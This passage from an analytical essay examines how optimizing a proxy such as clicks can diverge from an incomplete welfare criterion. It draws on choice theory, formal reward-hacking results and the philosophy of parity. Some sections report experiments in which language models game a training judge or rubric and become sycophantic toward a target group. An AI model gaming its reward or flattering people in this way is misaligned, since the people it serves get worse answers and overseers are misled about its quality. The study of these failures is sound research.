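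Bernheim and Rangel also show that if only the frame changes, CV-A is never below zero and CV-B is never above it. So an optimizer that changes what someone chooses from the same menu only by presenting the options differently never makes them unambiguously better or worse off according to P*. Ranking either chosen option above the other would contradict one of the person's choices.

### What wide search does

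The students chose among at most four plans at a time, but an optimizer might compare a million layouts. No published result seems to establish how many of them P* would rank, so the calculations below use an invented model. Every option has a random utility in each frame, and all these utilities are independent. One option is better than another only if its utility is higher in every frame.

With k frames, each of two options has probability (1/2)^k of having higher utility than the other in every frame. P* therefore ranks the pair with probability 2 × (1/2)^k = 2^(1−k), which is 1/2 for two frames and 1/512 for ten.

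To count the undominated options with two frames, line up all n options from best to worst according to the first frame. Only an option earlier in the line can be better than a given option in both frames. The option in position i is therefore undominated if it has the highest second-frame utility among the first i options. The chance of this is 1/i, because each of those options is equally likely to be the highest. The expected number of undominated options is the sum of these chances:

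1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

This is about 7.5 for a thousand options and 14.4 for a million, so a P* that ranks only half of the pairs can still reduce a million options to about 14.

The criterion rules out a smaller share of options as the number of frames grows. With three frames, about 104 out of a million options are undominated, compared with about three quarters of 1,000 options with ten frames.

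Wide search also finds unambiguous improvements. Suppose utilities are independent across ten frames and the baseline has the median utility in each. A random option beats the baseline in a given frame with probability 1/2, and in all ten with probability 1/1,024. The chance that at least one of 1,000 options beats it in all ten is 1 − (1,023/1,024)^1,000, or about 62%. With 10,000 options, the chance is more than 99.9%. A rule that allowed only unambiguous improvements would therefore usually leave at least one option available after a wide search.

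The optimizer may not pick the improvement. On average, about 998 of the 1,000 options are unranked against the baseline, one is better and one is worse. If the proxy is unrelated to welfare, the optimizer will almost certainly pick an unranked option.

A proxy that exactly matches the person's utility in one frame does only slightly better. Its highest-scoring option will almost certainly beat the baseline in that frame, so choosing it won't be a violation. But to be an unambiguous improvement, the option must also beat the baseline in the other nine frames, and the chance of that is 1/512. An optimizer using this proxy could run for years without a violation and still rarely make an unambiguous improvement.

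Independence is an extreme assumption, since the calm and hurried choices come from the same person. If the utilities instead follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of 1/2 between every two frames, P* ranks two random options with probability 2/(k + 1). The utility differences between two options in the k frames are correlated in the same way as the results of drawing k + 1 independent values from a normal distribution and subtracting the first from each of the others. These results all have the same sign when the first value is the smallest or the largest, which has probability 2/(k + 1).

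With ten frames, P* now ranks 18% of pairs, compared with 0.2% under independence. About 91 of the 1,000 options beat the median baseline in every frame, so the search is practically certain to find an improvement. Negative correlation reduces the share of pairs that P* ranks. If two frames rank all the options in exactly opposite orders, P* ranks no pairs, and searching more widely doesn't help.

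Positive correlation between the frames' utilities helps P* less in ranking the very best options. An extremely high utility in one frame probably comes partly from something peculiar to that frame, much as a very high proxy score in regressional Goodhart probably includes a large error. With normally distributed utilities and any correlation below 1, the chance that the same option is best in two frames falls towards zero as the number of options grows. When the best options differ, P* leaves them unranked against each other, even if it ranks most pairs of ordinary options.

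### Options nobody has faced

A high share of ranked pairs on familiar menus doesn't guarantee a high share elsewhere. Bernheim and Rangel describe an extreme case in a footnote about people who are inconsistent over time. In their model, a person discounts future utility by δ for each period of delay and multiplies all of it by a further factor β, which is below 1. The frame is the sequence of decisions that leads the person to a consumption plan. If consumption has no upper limit and utility is unbounded above and below, P* doesn't rank any plan with some consumption in every period above any other such plan.

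This happens because people may choose a bad plan to protect themselves from their own later choices. Let β be 0.5 and ignore δ. Tomorrow, the person would accept a loss of 100 units of utility the day after in return for 50 units immediately, since they would then count the loss as only 50. Today, they count the gain as 25 and the loss as 50, so the same deal looks bad. If keeping a good plan open today would also leave them free to take this deal tomorrow, they might commit to a worse plan today to avoid the temptation. If the gains and losses can be as large as we like, we can invent a temptation bad enough to justify committing to any plan. The person would then sometimes choose any given plan over any other.

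Bernheim and Rangel regard unlimited harm of this kind as more an artifact of the model than a plausible feature of behaviour, and they rule it out by assuming that the utility of consuming nothing is finite. P* can still be very weak over long periods. They point out that if the periods are days and β is noticeably below 1, P* may separate plans only over short horizons. With β at 0.95 and δ ignored, their formula can be used to compare two plans that each give a constant daily utility, measured from zero for consuming nothing. Over a week, P* ranks one plan above the other if its daily utility is about 11% higher. Over a year, its daily utility must be about 17 times as high.

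The data on real choices can't show how P* would perform on unfamiliar options. Bouacida and Martin limited the grocery menus to bundles that the person had bought at some point. They found that P* was good at predicting choices they hadn't used to construct it, but those choices came from the same kinds of menus.

No recorded menu includes a layout that nobody has seen. If the analyst requires evidence that the person sometimes chose one option over the other, as Bouacida and Martin do, P* leaves the new layout unranked against everything. The analyst can fill in the missing choices with a model of the person's behaviour, but the number of ranked pairs then depends on the model. If the model doesn't distinguish calm choices from hurried ones, it can't predict a conflict between them, so P* will rank every new layout.

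Covering more circumstances can also reveal more conflicts. Bernheim and Rangel warn that if an analyst tried to include every conceivable choice situation, inconsistencies might make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide". An optimizer that invents new layouts and new ways of presenting them adds to the situations the analyst has to cover, which makes this problem more likely. The useful figure is therefore the share of layout pairs that P* ranks, counting only the baseline and the layouts the optimizer might pick, and using choices collected in the frames the app will use. A high share among last year's layouts is a poor substitute, especially if the search has favoured layouts that do unusually well when people are in a hurry.

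## Testing whether the proxy contradicts the criterion

An analyst who knows which options P* ranks can check the proxy against those rankings by asking three questions. A proxy can fail on one and pass on the others.

- Does the proxy give the worse option in any ranked pair a higher score?
- Is the option with the highest score worse than another available option?
- Is that option worse than the baseline?

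In the news-feed example, the answers depend on whether layout B is available.

| | From S, A, B and D | From S, A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Layout with the most clicks | B | D |
| Reverses a ranked pair? | yes | yes |
| Worse than an available layout? | no | yes |
| Worse than the baseline? | no | yes |

Clicks reverse two of the three ranked pairs, since D gets more clicks than A or S. This does no harm while B is available, because the optimizer picks B and no layout is better than B. If the developers drop B, the same optimizer picks D, which is worse than both A and S. The first test can therefore reveal a fault in the proxy before the fault affects the optimizer's choice.

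The third test is the easiest to pass. Suppose we add a layout E that gets 40 clicks and has a utility of 5.5 in both frames. The optimizer picks E, which is better than S but worse than A. An analyst who compared E only with the baseline would report an improvement and miss that A is better.

Something like the first test is already in use. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) ask people to compare pairs of an AI system's runs. The researchers then check whether the proxy ranks each pair the same way, and use the pairs it gets wrong to correct it. People can also call two runs equally good, in which case a proxy that scores them differently has made an error. The test therefore has to leave out unranked pairs, because recording them as ties would count every difference between B's clicks and another layout's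 as an error.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn the first test into a definition. They study reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy, a rule for how to act in each situation, by trying to collect reward. A policy's value J is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

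J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₂ is the true reward and J₁ is the proxy, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable, because it never scores one set of rooms above another with a higher true reward.

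A small change in the true reward can make a proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts clean rooms is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom (2 rooms, worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone (1 room, worth 3).

These results assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also clean a room with some probability, the proxy that ignores the kitchen becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.6, is worth 0.6 under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these options in opposite orders.

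Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can use any stochastic policy (one that may choose actions at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

A policy's value is linear in how often it takes each action in each situation. If two such linear functions increase fastest in different directions, some small change raises one and lowers the other. A rich enough set of policies contains two that differ by this change, so the functions rank them in opposite orders. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, because policies in either set can still vary in every direction.

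According to the original theorem, any finite list of policies has a non-constant proxy that is unhackable but does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict, since it counts a reversal even if the optimizer would never encounter the policies involved. In their example, a system solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. If the proxy gave this a low score, it would count as a reversal, but it isn't a realistic worry. They suggest ignoring reversals that lower true reward by less than some threshold. With an incomplete criterion, the analyst would have to set this threshold separately for each utility function, because the functions' units aren't comparable.

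### From one true reward to several utility functions

Skalse and colleagues compare the proxy with one true reward, which ranks every option. We can replace that reward with a set of admissible utility functions u₁, …, uₙ, chosen so that one option is better than another exactly when every function ranks it higher. In the feed example, these are the calm and hurried utilities. This extension seems to be unpublished, but each step of the derivation below is standard.

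Let the options be lotteries, and let M be a proxy that scores a lottery by its average score, just as each utility function does. Assume that at least one pair is ranked and that the options are rich enough to include small changes of probability in every direction. Then M reverses no ranked pair exactly when

M = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c,

where no weight wᵢ is negative and c is a constant.

One half of this is easy to prove. If x is better than y, every uᵢ is higher at x, so a sum of the uᵢ with non-negative weights can't be lower at x than at y.

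For the other half, let d be a change in the probabilities, and write uᵢ(d) and M(d) for its effects on utility and on the proxy. Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, says that exactly one of the following is true:

- there are non-negative weights with M(d) = w₁u₁(d) + … + wₙuₙ(d) for every d, or
- there is some d for which no uᵢ(d) is negative but M(d) is.

Suppose the second is true. This d may leave some utilities unchanged, so it might not be an unambiguous improvement. But some pair is ranked, so there is a change e that raises every utility. If we add a small enough amount of e to d, the combined change raises every utility and still lowers M. Two of the available options differ by a small multiple of this combined change, and M ranks them in the wrong order. A proxy that reverses no ranked pair must therefore be a weighted sum.

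With only one utility function, M must be either a constant or a positive multiple of that function plus a constant, which is the theorem of Skalse and colleagues. The assumption that some pair is ranked is also necessary. If u₂ is the negative of u₁, no option is better than any other, so there is no ranking to reverse and every proxy passes the test.

The result can expose a fault that comparing the layouts one by one would miss. Suppose that the app has only S, A and B. The only ranked pair is A over S, and A gets more clicks, so the proxy passes the first test. But on these three layouts,

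clicks = (26 × calm utility − 12 × hurried utility) / 7.

The negative weight means that the proxy must contradict the criterion for some lottery. If the app shows B on a random 20% of days and S on the rest, the person has an expected calm utility of 5.8, an expected hurried utility of 4.4 and 14 expected clicks. Showing A every day gives them a utility of 6 in both frames and 12 clicks. A is better in both frames, but the lottery gets more clicks. Many apps already randomize what they show, so an analyst shouldn't assume that a short list of layouts covers all the options.

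### Two older theorems

The result resembles a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) states it for a society that maximizes expected utility and whose members all do the same. If the society ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member does, its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs, with non-negative weights, plus a constant. Here the frames correspond to the members and the proxy to the society. A forum post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies the theorem to an AI system that must combine many people's preferences. It argues that any method other than adding up their utilities could lead to a choice that is bad for everyone.

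Danan and colleagues extend Harsanyi's theorem to members who can't rank every lottery. This is useful if the person's choices leave some options unranked even within a frame, as Steiner would expect. Each frame then has a set of utility functions instead of one, and an acceptable proxy is a weighted sum that uses one function from each set. If the sets are infinite, the proxy may be only a limit of such sums unless a further technical condition holds.

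The other theorem explains when admissible utility functions exist. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) shows that a set of utility functions can represent an incomplete preference between lotteries if the preference satisfies the standard expected utility axioms other than completeness. In this representation, one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected value.

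These axioms include transitivity, which P* violates in the earlier three-option example. No set of utility functions can reproduce its rankings there, because if all of them rank a above b and b above c, they all rank a above c. An analyst can't use the weighted-sum test in such a case but can still check the ranked pairs one at a time.

Several sets of functions can represent the same preference. In the feed example, adding the average of calm and hurried utility to the set changes no ranking, since the average is higher whenever both are. A 2002 version of the paper, signed Manolo, proves that all such sets generate the same weighted sums, once limits and added constants are included, so the analyst can use any of them for the test.

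### The weights a proxy supplies

If a criterion ranks every lottery, the only non-constant proxies that pass the first test are rescaled copies of it. An incomplete criterion allows many more. In the feed example, calm utility, hurried utility and every weighted average of the two pass.

A non-constant proxy of this kind also passes the other two tests. At least one of its weights is positive, so it scores the better option in every ranked pair strictly higher. Therefore, no available option, including the baseline, can be better than its top-scoring option.

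However, each of these proxies also ranks options that the criterion leaves unranked. Let w be the weight on calm utility and 1 − w the weight on hurried utility. A scores 6 and B scores 9w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 7w. The scores are equal when w is 4/7, or about 0.571. A proxy with a calm weight of 0.57 ranks A higher and one with a weight of 0.58 ranks B higher, though neither contradicts any of the person's consistent choices.

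The switch at 4/7 depends on the arbitrary units in the table of utilities. Doubling the hurried utilities moves it to 8/11. The trade between A and B stays the same. It gains 3 points of calm utility and loses 4 points of hurried utility in the original units, and a proxy has to rank the gain against the loss.

An optimizer can turn a slight difference in weights into a large difference in outcomes, since it always shows B at a weight of 0.58 and never at 0.57. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a similar effect in AI systems trained on many people's judgments. The learned reward has to combine those judgments, and further optimization can amplify the choices made in combining them.

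In the 2002 version of their paper, Dubra and colleagues also consider replacing the set of utility functions with a single function that respects every ranking. They point out that the original preference can't be recovered from this function. Maximizing the function finds one undominated option, whereas keeping the whole set lets us find them all. An analyst given only a weighted proxy can't tell which of its rankings come from the person and which come from the weights.

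Weights can also be used for the second test when the optimizer can randomize, because an option is then undominated exactly when it is the best available under some non-negative weights that aren't all zero. B passes because it is best whenever the weight on calm is above 4/7.

If the optimizer can't randomize, an undominated option may not be best under any weights. For example, suppose layout F has a calm utility of 7 and a hurried utility of 4.5, and neither A nor B is better than F on both. Showing A 65% of the time and B 35% of the time gives expected utilities of 7.05 and 4.6, so F fails the test once lotteries are available.

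### Testing under increasing optimization

An optimizer usually improves its proxy score gradually, and a proxy that works well at first may fail later. We can check for this by plotting expected welfare against the proxy score. The plot requires a welfare number for each option, which an incomplete criterion doesn't provide, so we can draw a separate curve for each admissible utility function.

OpenAI describes a simple method for one true objective, called "best-of-n" sampling. It draws n options at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means more optimization. We can estimate the whole curve from one batch of samples by averaging over all the ways of picking n of them. With several utility functions, we can reuse the same batch and score each option once under each function.

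The table applies this to the feed example, with every layout equally likely on each draw and repeats allowed. The last two columns leave out B, which makes calm and hurried utility always equal, so one column covers both.

| Draws | Clicks | Calm utility | Hurried utility | Clicks without B | Either utility without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 6.00 | 4.25 | 14.0 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 22.3 | 6.63 | 3.56 | 16.2 | 4.78 |
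| 4 | 26.3 | 7.54 | 2.75 | 18.4 | 4.38 |
| Very many | 30.0 | 9.00 | 2.00 | 20.0 | 4.00 |

Without B, both utilities fall as clicks rise. Choosing with one draw and choosing with four each produce a lottery, and the one-draw lottery is better under every admissible function. The extra optimization is therefore a violation. With B, calm utility rises and hurried utility falls, so the criterion doesn't rank more optimization against less. Whether that also counts as a failure depends on why the criterion doesn't rank them.

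If all the curves fall, we can also conclude that the proxy isn't a weighted sum with non-negative weights. The average score of such a proxy is a weighted sum of the curves plus a constant, so when the score rises, at least one curve with a positive weight must rise too. A single falling curve proves much less, because a proxy that copies calm utility can lower hurried utility without reversing any ranked pair.

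The averages can hide violations. With two draws from all four layouts, the optimizer picks D over A or S a quarter of the time, but the calm curve rises because the optimizer also picks B more often. The curves should therefore only supplement the pairwise test.

### Weak, strong and benign outcomes

Most research on these curves concerns a single goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the proxy M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ, as in regressional Goodhart, and examine how G and M are related among the options with the highest M. Further optimization is useless for the goal in a weak Goodhart outcome and harmful to it in a strong one.

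The outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies occur. If G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ξ follows an exponential distribution, the expected goal rises at first and then stays flat. If G and ξ are both normally distributed, the correlation between G and M among the top options falls to zero extremely slowly. But if ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very high scores come mostly from huge discrepancies, and the correlation can become negative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that even when the overall correlation is 0.9, selecting much less than the top half of the options can be counterproductive.

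*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that G and ξ are independent and defines the outcomes by what happens to the goal as the threshold for M rises.

| Outcome | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | its expected value approaches its maximum, and M stays positively correlated with it |
| Benign | its expected value approaches its maximum, though the correlation falls to zero |
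| Weak | its expected value stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | its expected value falls to its minimum |

With several utility functions, the same proxy can have a benign outcome under one and a strong outcome under another. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that, for normal distributions, the expected value of the goal G among options whose proxy score M exceeds a high threshold m is roughly m × Cov(G, M)/Var(M). They assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy between goal and proxy, which makes the covariance positive. We can apply the formula to each utility function in turn, but the covariance need not be positive for all of them.

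For example, suppose that clicks have a correlation of 0.5 with calm utility and −0.3 with hurried utility, and all three are jointly normal. Layouts that average 3 standard deviations above the mean in clicks will average 1.5 above it in calm utility and 0.9 below it in hurried utility. As the click threshold for selecting layouts rises, their average calm utility increases without limit and their average hurried utility decreases without limit. We would have to choose a frame to call the outcome benign or strong.

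The curves may also rise together before falling at different points. Suppose that hurried utility peaks at 20 clicks and calm utility at 30. Optimizing up to 20 clicks raises both, and going beyond 30 lowers both. Between 20 and 30, hurried utility falls while calm utility rises, so the criterion doesn't rank those options against each other. The single breaking point in the usual picture of Goodhart's law becomes an interval, which is wider when the peaks are farther apart. Maier and colleagues argue that even a single breaking point can't be located in advance, so an analyst should expect to find these peaks only by testing options at each level of optimization.

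### One model and several evaluators

Recent experiments on AI systems have produced many single-goal curves. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes language models trained to score well with one AI judge and then scored by a stronger "gold-standard" judge. All the models eventually received very high scores from the training judge, but their gold-standard scores fell as training went on, most of all when the training judge didn't reason before scoring. If the gold-standard judge's score is the goal, this is clear evidence of divergence. But the experiment used only one such judge, so it can't show a conflict between admissible goals.

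Other experiments score one optimized model with evaluators that disagree. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, with an AI judge scoring the answers against a rubric (a checklist of what a good answer should contain). Three stronger judges then applied the same rubric. When the training judge was weak, its scores rose sharply while the stronger judges' scores levelled off. In medicine, the share of rubric items newly credited by the training judge that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%.

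A better training judge largely fixed this problem but exposed another. Judges using the rubric rated the trained model above the original, while judges without the rubric rated the original higher. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

Mahmoud and colleagues treat this as reward hacking because they regard the rubric as a proxy for overall quality. On that view, only the judgments of overall quality count, and training made the model worse. An analyst who considered completeness and accuracy separate admissible standards would have to leave the two models unranked. We can't tell from the scores which view is right, just as we can't tell from the feed data whether hurried choices are evidence of welfare.

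In another experiment, the training method determined whether the evaluators disagreed. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer survey questions like a particular demographic group, such as Democrats or people on low incomes. On questions where groups differ, they measured how often a model's answer matched the most common answer in its own group and in other groups.

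| Training | Matches own group | Matches other groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the group's answers | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 40.6% | 28.0% |

If we treat each column as an admissible utility function, fine-tuning is better than no training because it improves both columns. Training on pairs improves the match with the target group more than fine-tuning does, but it slightly worsens the match with other groups, so it is unranked against both alternatives. It would be the best of the three if we looked only at the target group. The ranking of fine-tuning over no training is tentative, because the changes for other groups are only about one percentage point and the significance tests Zhao and colleagues report for this comparison concern the gap between the two columns.

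*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that reward models with similar performance on their training data can give sharply different scores once the optimized system behaves in ways the data didn't cover. The curves, like the count of ranked pairs, should therefore cover the options that the optimizer finds. If some curves rise and others fall there, the person's choices may really conflict, or some of the models that predict those choices may be wrong about unfamiliar options, and the plot doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

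## Finding out why the criterion is silent, and whether the proxy has failed

In the news-feed example, a proxy that copies calm utility passes all three tests and selects layout B, which P* doesn't rank against the baseline S. An analyst could call this outcome harmless, undefined or a distinct kind of failure. The right description depends on why P* leaves the two layouts unranked.

### Three answers

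The best support for the harmless answer comes from Sen. In one of his examples, terrorists plan to destroy the historic city of Nineveh, without killing anyone, and to kill a thousand people somewhere else. A man called Ashraf can prevent only one of the two. He may reason as far as possible and still find that neither rescue is at least as good as the other. Sen regards this as a conclusion rather than a failure to reach one. Ashraf can reasonably save either the city or the people, as long as he doesn't pick something worse than both.

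On this view, an optimizer that moves someone from S to B has done nothing wrong, and anyone who objects should name an available layout that is better than B. This defence applies only to undominated options. A layout with a calm utility of 8 and a hurried utility of 1 is also unranked against S, but B has higher utility in both frames, so choosing that layout while B is available is a violation.

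The defence is open to dispute even for undominated options. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, report Ruth Chang's view that an option's being undominated isn't enough to make choosing it rational. They suggest it may be enough in some situations but not in others.

One answer is that whether the proxy has failed is undefined, because there is no ranking here for it to diverge from. This is more cautious than calling the move harmless, because it treats the statement "B is worse than S" as neither true nor false, rather than as false. An analyst who has no idea whether a change hurt someone would be misleading readers by reporting that it didn't.

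The argument for calling this a distinct failure is that the proxy settles a question the person's choices left open. Steiner imagines an AI that resolves every apparent deadlock between people's moral intuitions in favour of whatever produces the most paperclips. It is hard to call any single decision wrong, but the pattern is alarming because paperclips have nothing to do with the questions being decided. An app with millions of users could similarly use clicks to choose between layouts when users' calm and hurried choices conflict. Nobody would have decided that the layout with more clicks should always win, or win for everyone at once.

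An analyst can check for this pattern by counting how often the app showed the layout with more clicks when the two layouts were unranked. If clicks had no influence on the choice, this would happen about half the time. The chance of it happening in all of 20 independent cases would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

The pattern is strong evidence that clicks settled the questions P* left open, but it isn't evidence that anyone is worse off. Those questions had to be settled somehow, and P* gives no reason to prefer a coin toss to a click count. The complaint is about who should have decided, and it is more serious for some gaps in P* than for others.

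### Five causes of a gap

Sen distinguishes "tentative" gaps, which more information or thought might close, from "assertive" gaps, which remain after the reasoning is complete. Discarded choices, missing choices and unknown facts usually produce tentative gaps. Conflicts between frames, vague comparisons and options that are on a par can produce assertive gaps.

| Cause | What points to it |
|---|---|
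| The analyst discarded the relevant choices | A ranking appears when the analyst restores them |
| Nobody has faced these options | No recorded menu contains both |
| Someone is missing a fact | The person's choices agree once they assume an answer |
| Choices conflict between frames | Choices are steady within each frame and opposite between them |
| The options are on a par, or the comparison is vague | The person would accept either option in a single frame, and a small improvement to one doesn't change that |

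The easiest cause to check is the analyst's own removal of choices from the data. Suppose the analyst discards the hurried choices because a pop-up hid part of the screen, and the calm ones because a label misdescribed B. No evidence about B remains, so if P* requires evidence for each ranking, as Bouacida and Martin's version does, B is unranked against every other option. The harmless answer would be absurd here, since an analyst could make any layout undominated by discarding every choice against it.

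Restoring the choices may show that the person always rejected B. This is a reason to correct the false label and ask again, but it doesn't establish that B is worse, because they may have rejected it only because of the label.

The harmless answer fails for a similar reason when nobody has faced the options. A new layout is undominated because nobody has had the chance to choose anything over it. If being undominated were enough, the least-tested layouts would always be acceptable. The undefined answer describes this gap correctly, but it doesn't excuse a developer who could easily have run a trial first.

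A trial can't always supply the missing information. Sen points out that some gaps can't be closed in practice, and that we often have to guess at future consequences. Someone can try two layouts for a week each before choosing, but they can't try each for ten years.

An unknown fact can also leave options unranked when the person knows what they want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that options which seem incommensurable may be ranked in a way we don't know. For example, suppose that layout H has a utility of 7 in both frames if it doesn't disturb the person's sleep and 2 if it does, and that S has a utility of 5. If p is the probability that H disturbs their sleep, its expected utility is 7 − 5p, so H is better than S when p is below 0.4 and worse when p is above it. If estimates of p run from 0.2 to 0.6, the analyst can't rank the layouts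 yet, but might be able to after a sleep study.

A choice made under this kind of ignorance can be reasonable and still do harm. Sen discusses Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't tell which was better. The ass should have eaten from either one, even though one was probably larger and it might have picked the smaller. Likewise, if H turns out to disturb the person's sleep, the app gave them something worse than S, even if nobody could have known. The undefined answer is also wrong here, because the person's ranking of the possible results has no gaps.

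Repeated choices make conflicts between frames easiest to identify. Suppose the person chooses between S and B 20 times in each frame, and picks B 19 times when calm and twice when hurried. If the frame made no difference, the chance that at least 19 of these 21 choices of B would fall in the calm frame is about 1 in 34 million. If the person instead picked B 11 times when calm and 10 times when hurried, the frame would explain very little, and the analyst should look for why the person's choices vary within each frame.

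The analyst should also check that the person is answering the same question in both frames. Andersson and Herlitz endorse Chang's point that one thing is better than another only in some respect. Calling Paris better than the English town of Slough makes little sense without adding something like "for a romantic weekend". The person might judge the layouts as sources of news when calm and as quick distractions when hurried. If so, asking which layout they want for a stated purpose could remove the conflict.

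If the conflict remains, the harmless answer ignores that the person rejected B 18 times out of 20 when hurried. P* leaves B and S unranked because there is evidence on both sides, not because evidence against B is missing. It is also odd to call the comparison undefined when the choices in each frame so clearly favor one layout. The distinct-failure answer fits this gap best, because a click count settled a conflict between two of the person's own ways of choosing. Asking the person wouldn't produce a neutral verdict, for the reason Bernheim and Rangel gave, but it would leave the decision with the person whose feed it is.

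### Parity and vagueness

Some gaps in the ranking remain even within one frame, with full information and a stated purpose. Chang's examples in *The Possibility of Parity* include comparing Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity, and an afternoon at a museum with one spent hiking in the woods.

An analyst can use the small-improvement argument to tell such a gap from a tie. Suppose the person would accept either the museum or the hike. If free coffee makes the museum better for them but they would still accept the hike, the two outings weren't tied. Raz called this pattern the "mark of incommensurability".

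Bernheim and Rangel's definitions give the same result if the person also faces all three options at once. The person would then accept the hike or the museum with coffee, but not the museum without coffee. Because they would choose the hike but not the plain museum from this set, the two don't count as equally good. Neither counts as better, because the person would accept either when those are the only options. An analyst who offered only that pair would have recorded a tie.

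The main reply to the argument is that the comparison may be vague. The argument requires the claim that the museum with coffee is better than the hike to be false, but the person's hesitation may only mean that the claim isn't clearly true.

Suppose the museum scores 8 for interest and 3 for fresh air, while the hike scores 3 and 8. "Better" is vague about how much interest matters, and any weight w on interest from 0.4 to 0.6 is an acceptable way to make it precise. The museum's total is 3 + 5w and the hike's is 8 − 5w, so the museum is better when w is above 0.5. Coffee raises the museum's interest score to 8.2, which lowers that threshold to about 0.49. Each outing is still better at some acceptable weights, so the coffee doesn't settle which is better. But at almost every weight, one outing is better than the other. *The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that the argument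 can't distinguish incomparable options from options whose comparison is vague in this way.

In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, John Broome calls a gap "soft" if it consists only of vagueness. In a "hard" gap, it is definite that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good. Broome thinks all the gaps in "better than" are soft.

He used to argue for this with what he called the collapsing principle. Suppose it is definite that X isn't better than Y, but not definite that Y isn't better than X. Y then has the stronger claim to be better, so according to the principle it definitely is better. This would rule out hard gaps. At the edge of a hard gap there would be borderline options, which definitely aren't worse than S but might be better. The principle would make all of these definitely better, so the edge would have to be sharp, which is implausible for a word like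 "better".

Broome accepts Luke Elson's counterexample to the principle. Elson prefers holidays in large countries to holidays in other countries, and doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland definitely isn't large, and France is a borderline case. So Ireland definitely isn't better than France, while France may or may not be better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, which would require France to be definitely large. Comparing France with China, which is definitely large, similarly implies that France is definitely not large.

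Broome still thinks the principle may hold in common cases, but he now puts more weight on the fact that gaps seem to be graded. He uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in occupied France who must choose between caring for his mother and trying to join the Free French in Britain. As the journey gets safer, leaving seems to come closer to being better. Vagueness explains this, because more ways of making "better" precise favour leaving. In the museum example, coffee raises the share of acceptable weights that favour the museum from 50% to about 55%. This explanation doesn't work for a hard gap, where it is equally definite throughout that leaving isn't better. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive, and *Incommensurability and Vagueness* disputes the claim that vagueness leaves no room for other kinds of gap.

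If Chang is right about parity, options in such gaps are comparable after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Chang's "chaining argument" for this view. It uses a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the one before, and ends with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and so comparable with him. Chang holds that a small change in one respect can't make two comparable artists incomparable, so, working back along the line, Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that the argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". It resembles the old paradox in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, so even a single grain must be a heap.

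Whether the harmless or the undefined answer is right depends on how this dispute is resolved. If two options are on a par, or if the gap between them is hard, it is false that either is worse, as the harmless answer requires. If the comparison is vague, there may be no fact about whether the proxy picked the worse one. The analyst can't tell these cases apart by offering small improvements, because the person would hesitate the same way in every case. But the practical stakes are usually low. If an app picks the museum because of its ticket sales, the person has little to complain about, since they would have accepted either outing. The stakes may be higher over a long run of such decisions.

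Parity can also apply to conflicts between frames. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Wlodek Rabinowicz's proposal that two things are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one, and that one is better if rationality requires preferring it. The person in the feed example prefers B when calm and S when hurried. If both preferences are permissible, the layouts are on a par. P* doesn't establish that they are permissible, because it records what someone chooses, not whether the choices are rational.

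Overlap between two layouts' score ranges does not reliably indicate parity, because a range doesn't record which score belongs to which frame. B ranges from 2 to 9, and the layout with utilities of 8 and 1 ranges from 1 to 8. The ranges overlap, though B is better in both frames. *Parity, interval value, and choice* makes the more general claim that no representation of values as intervals is compatible with parity.

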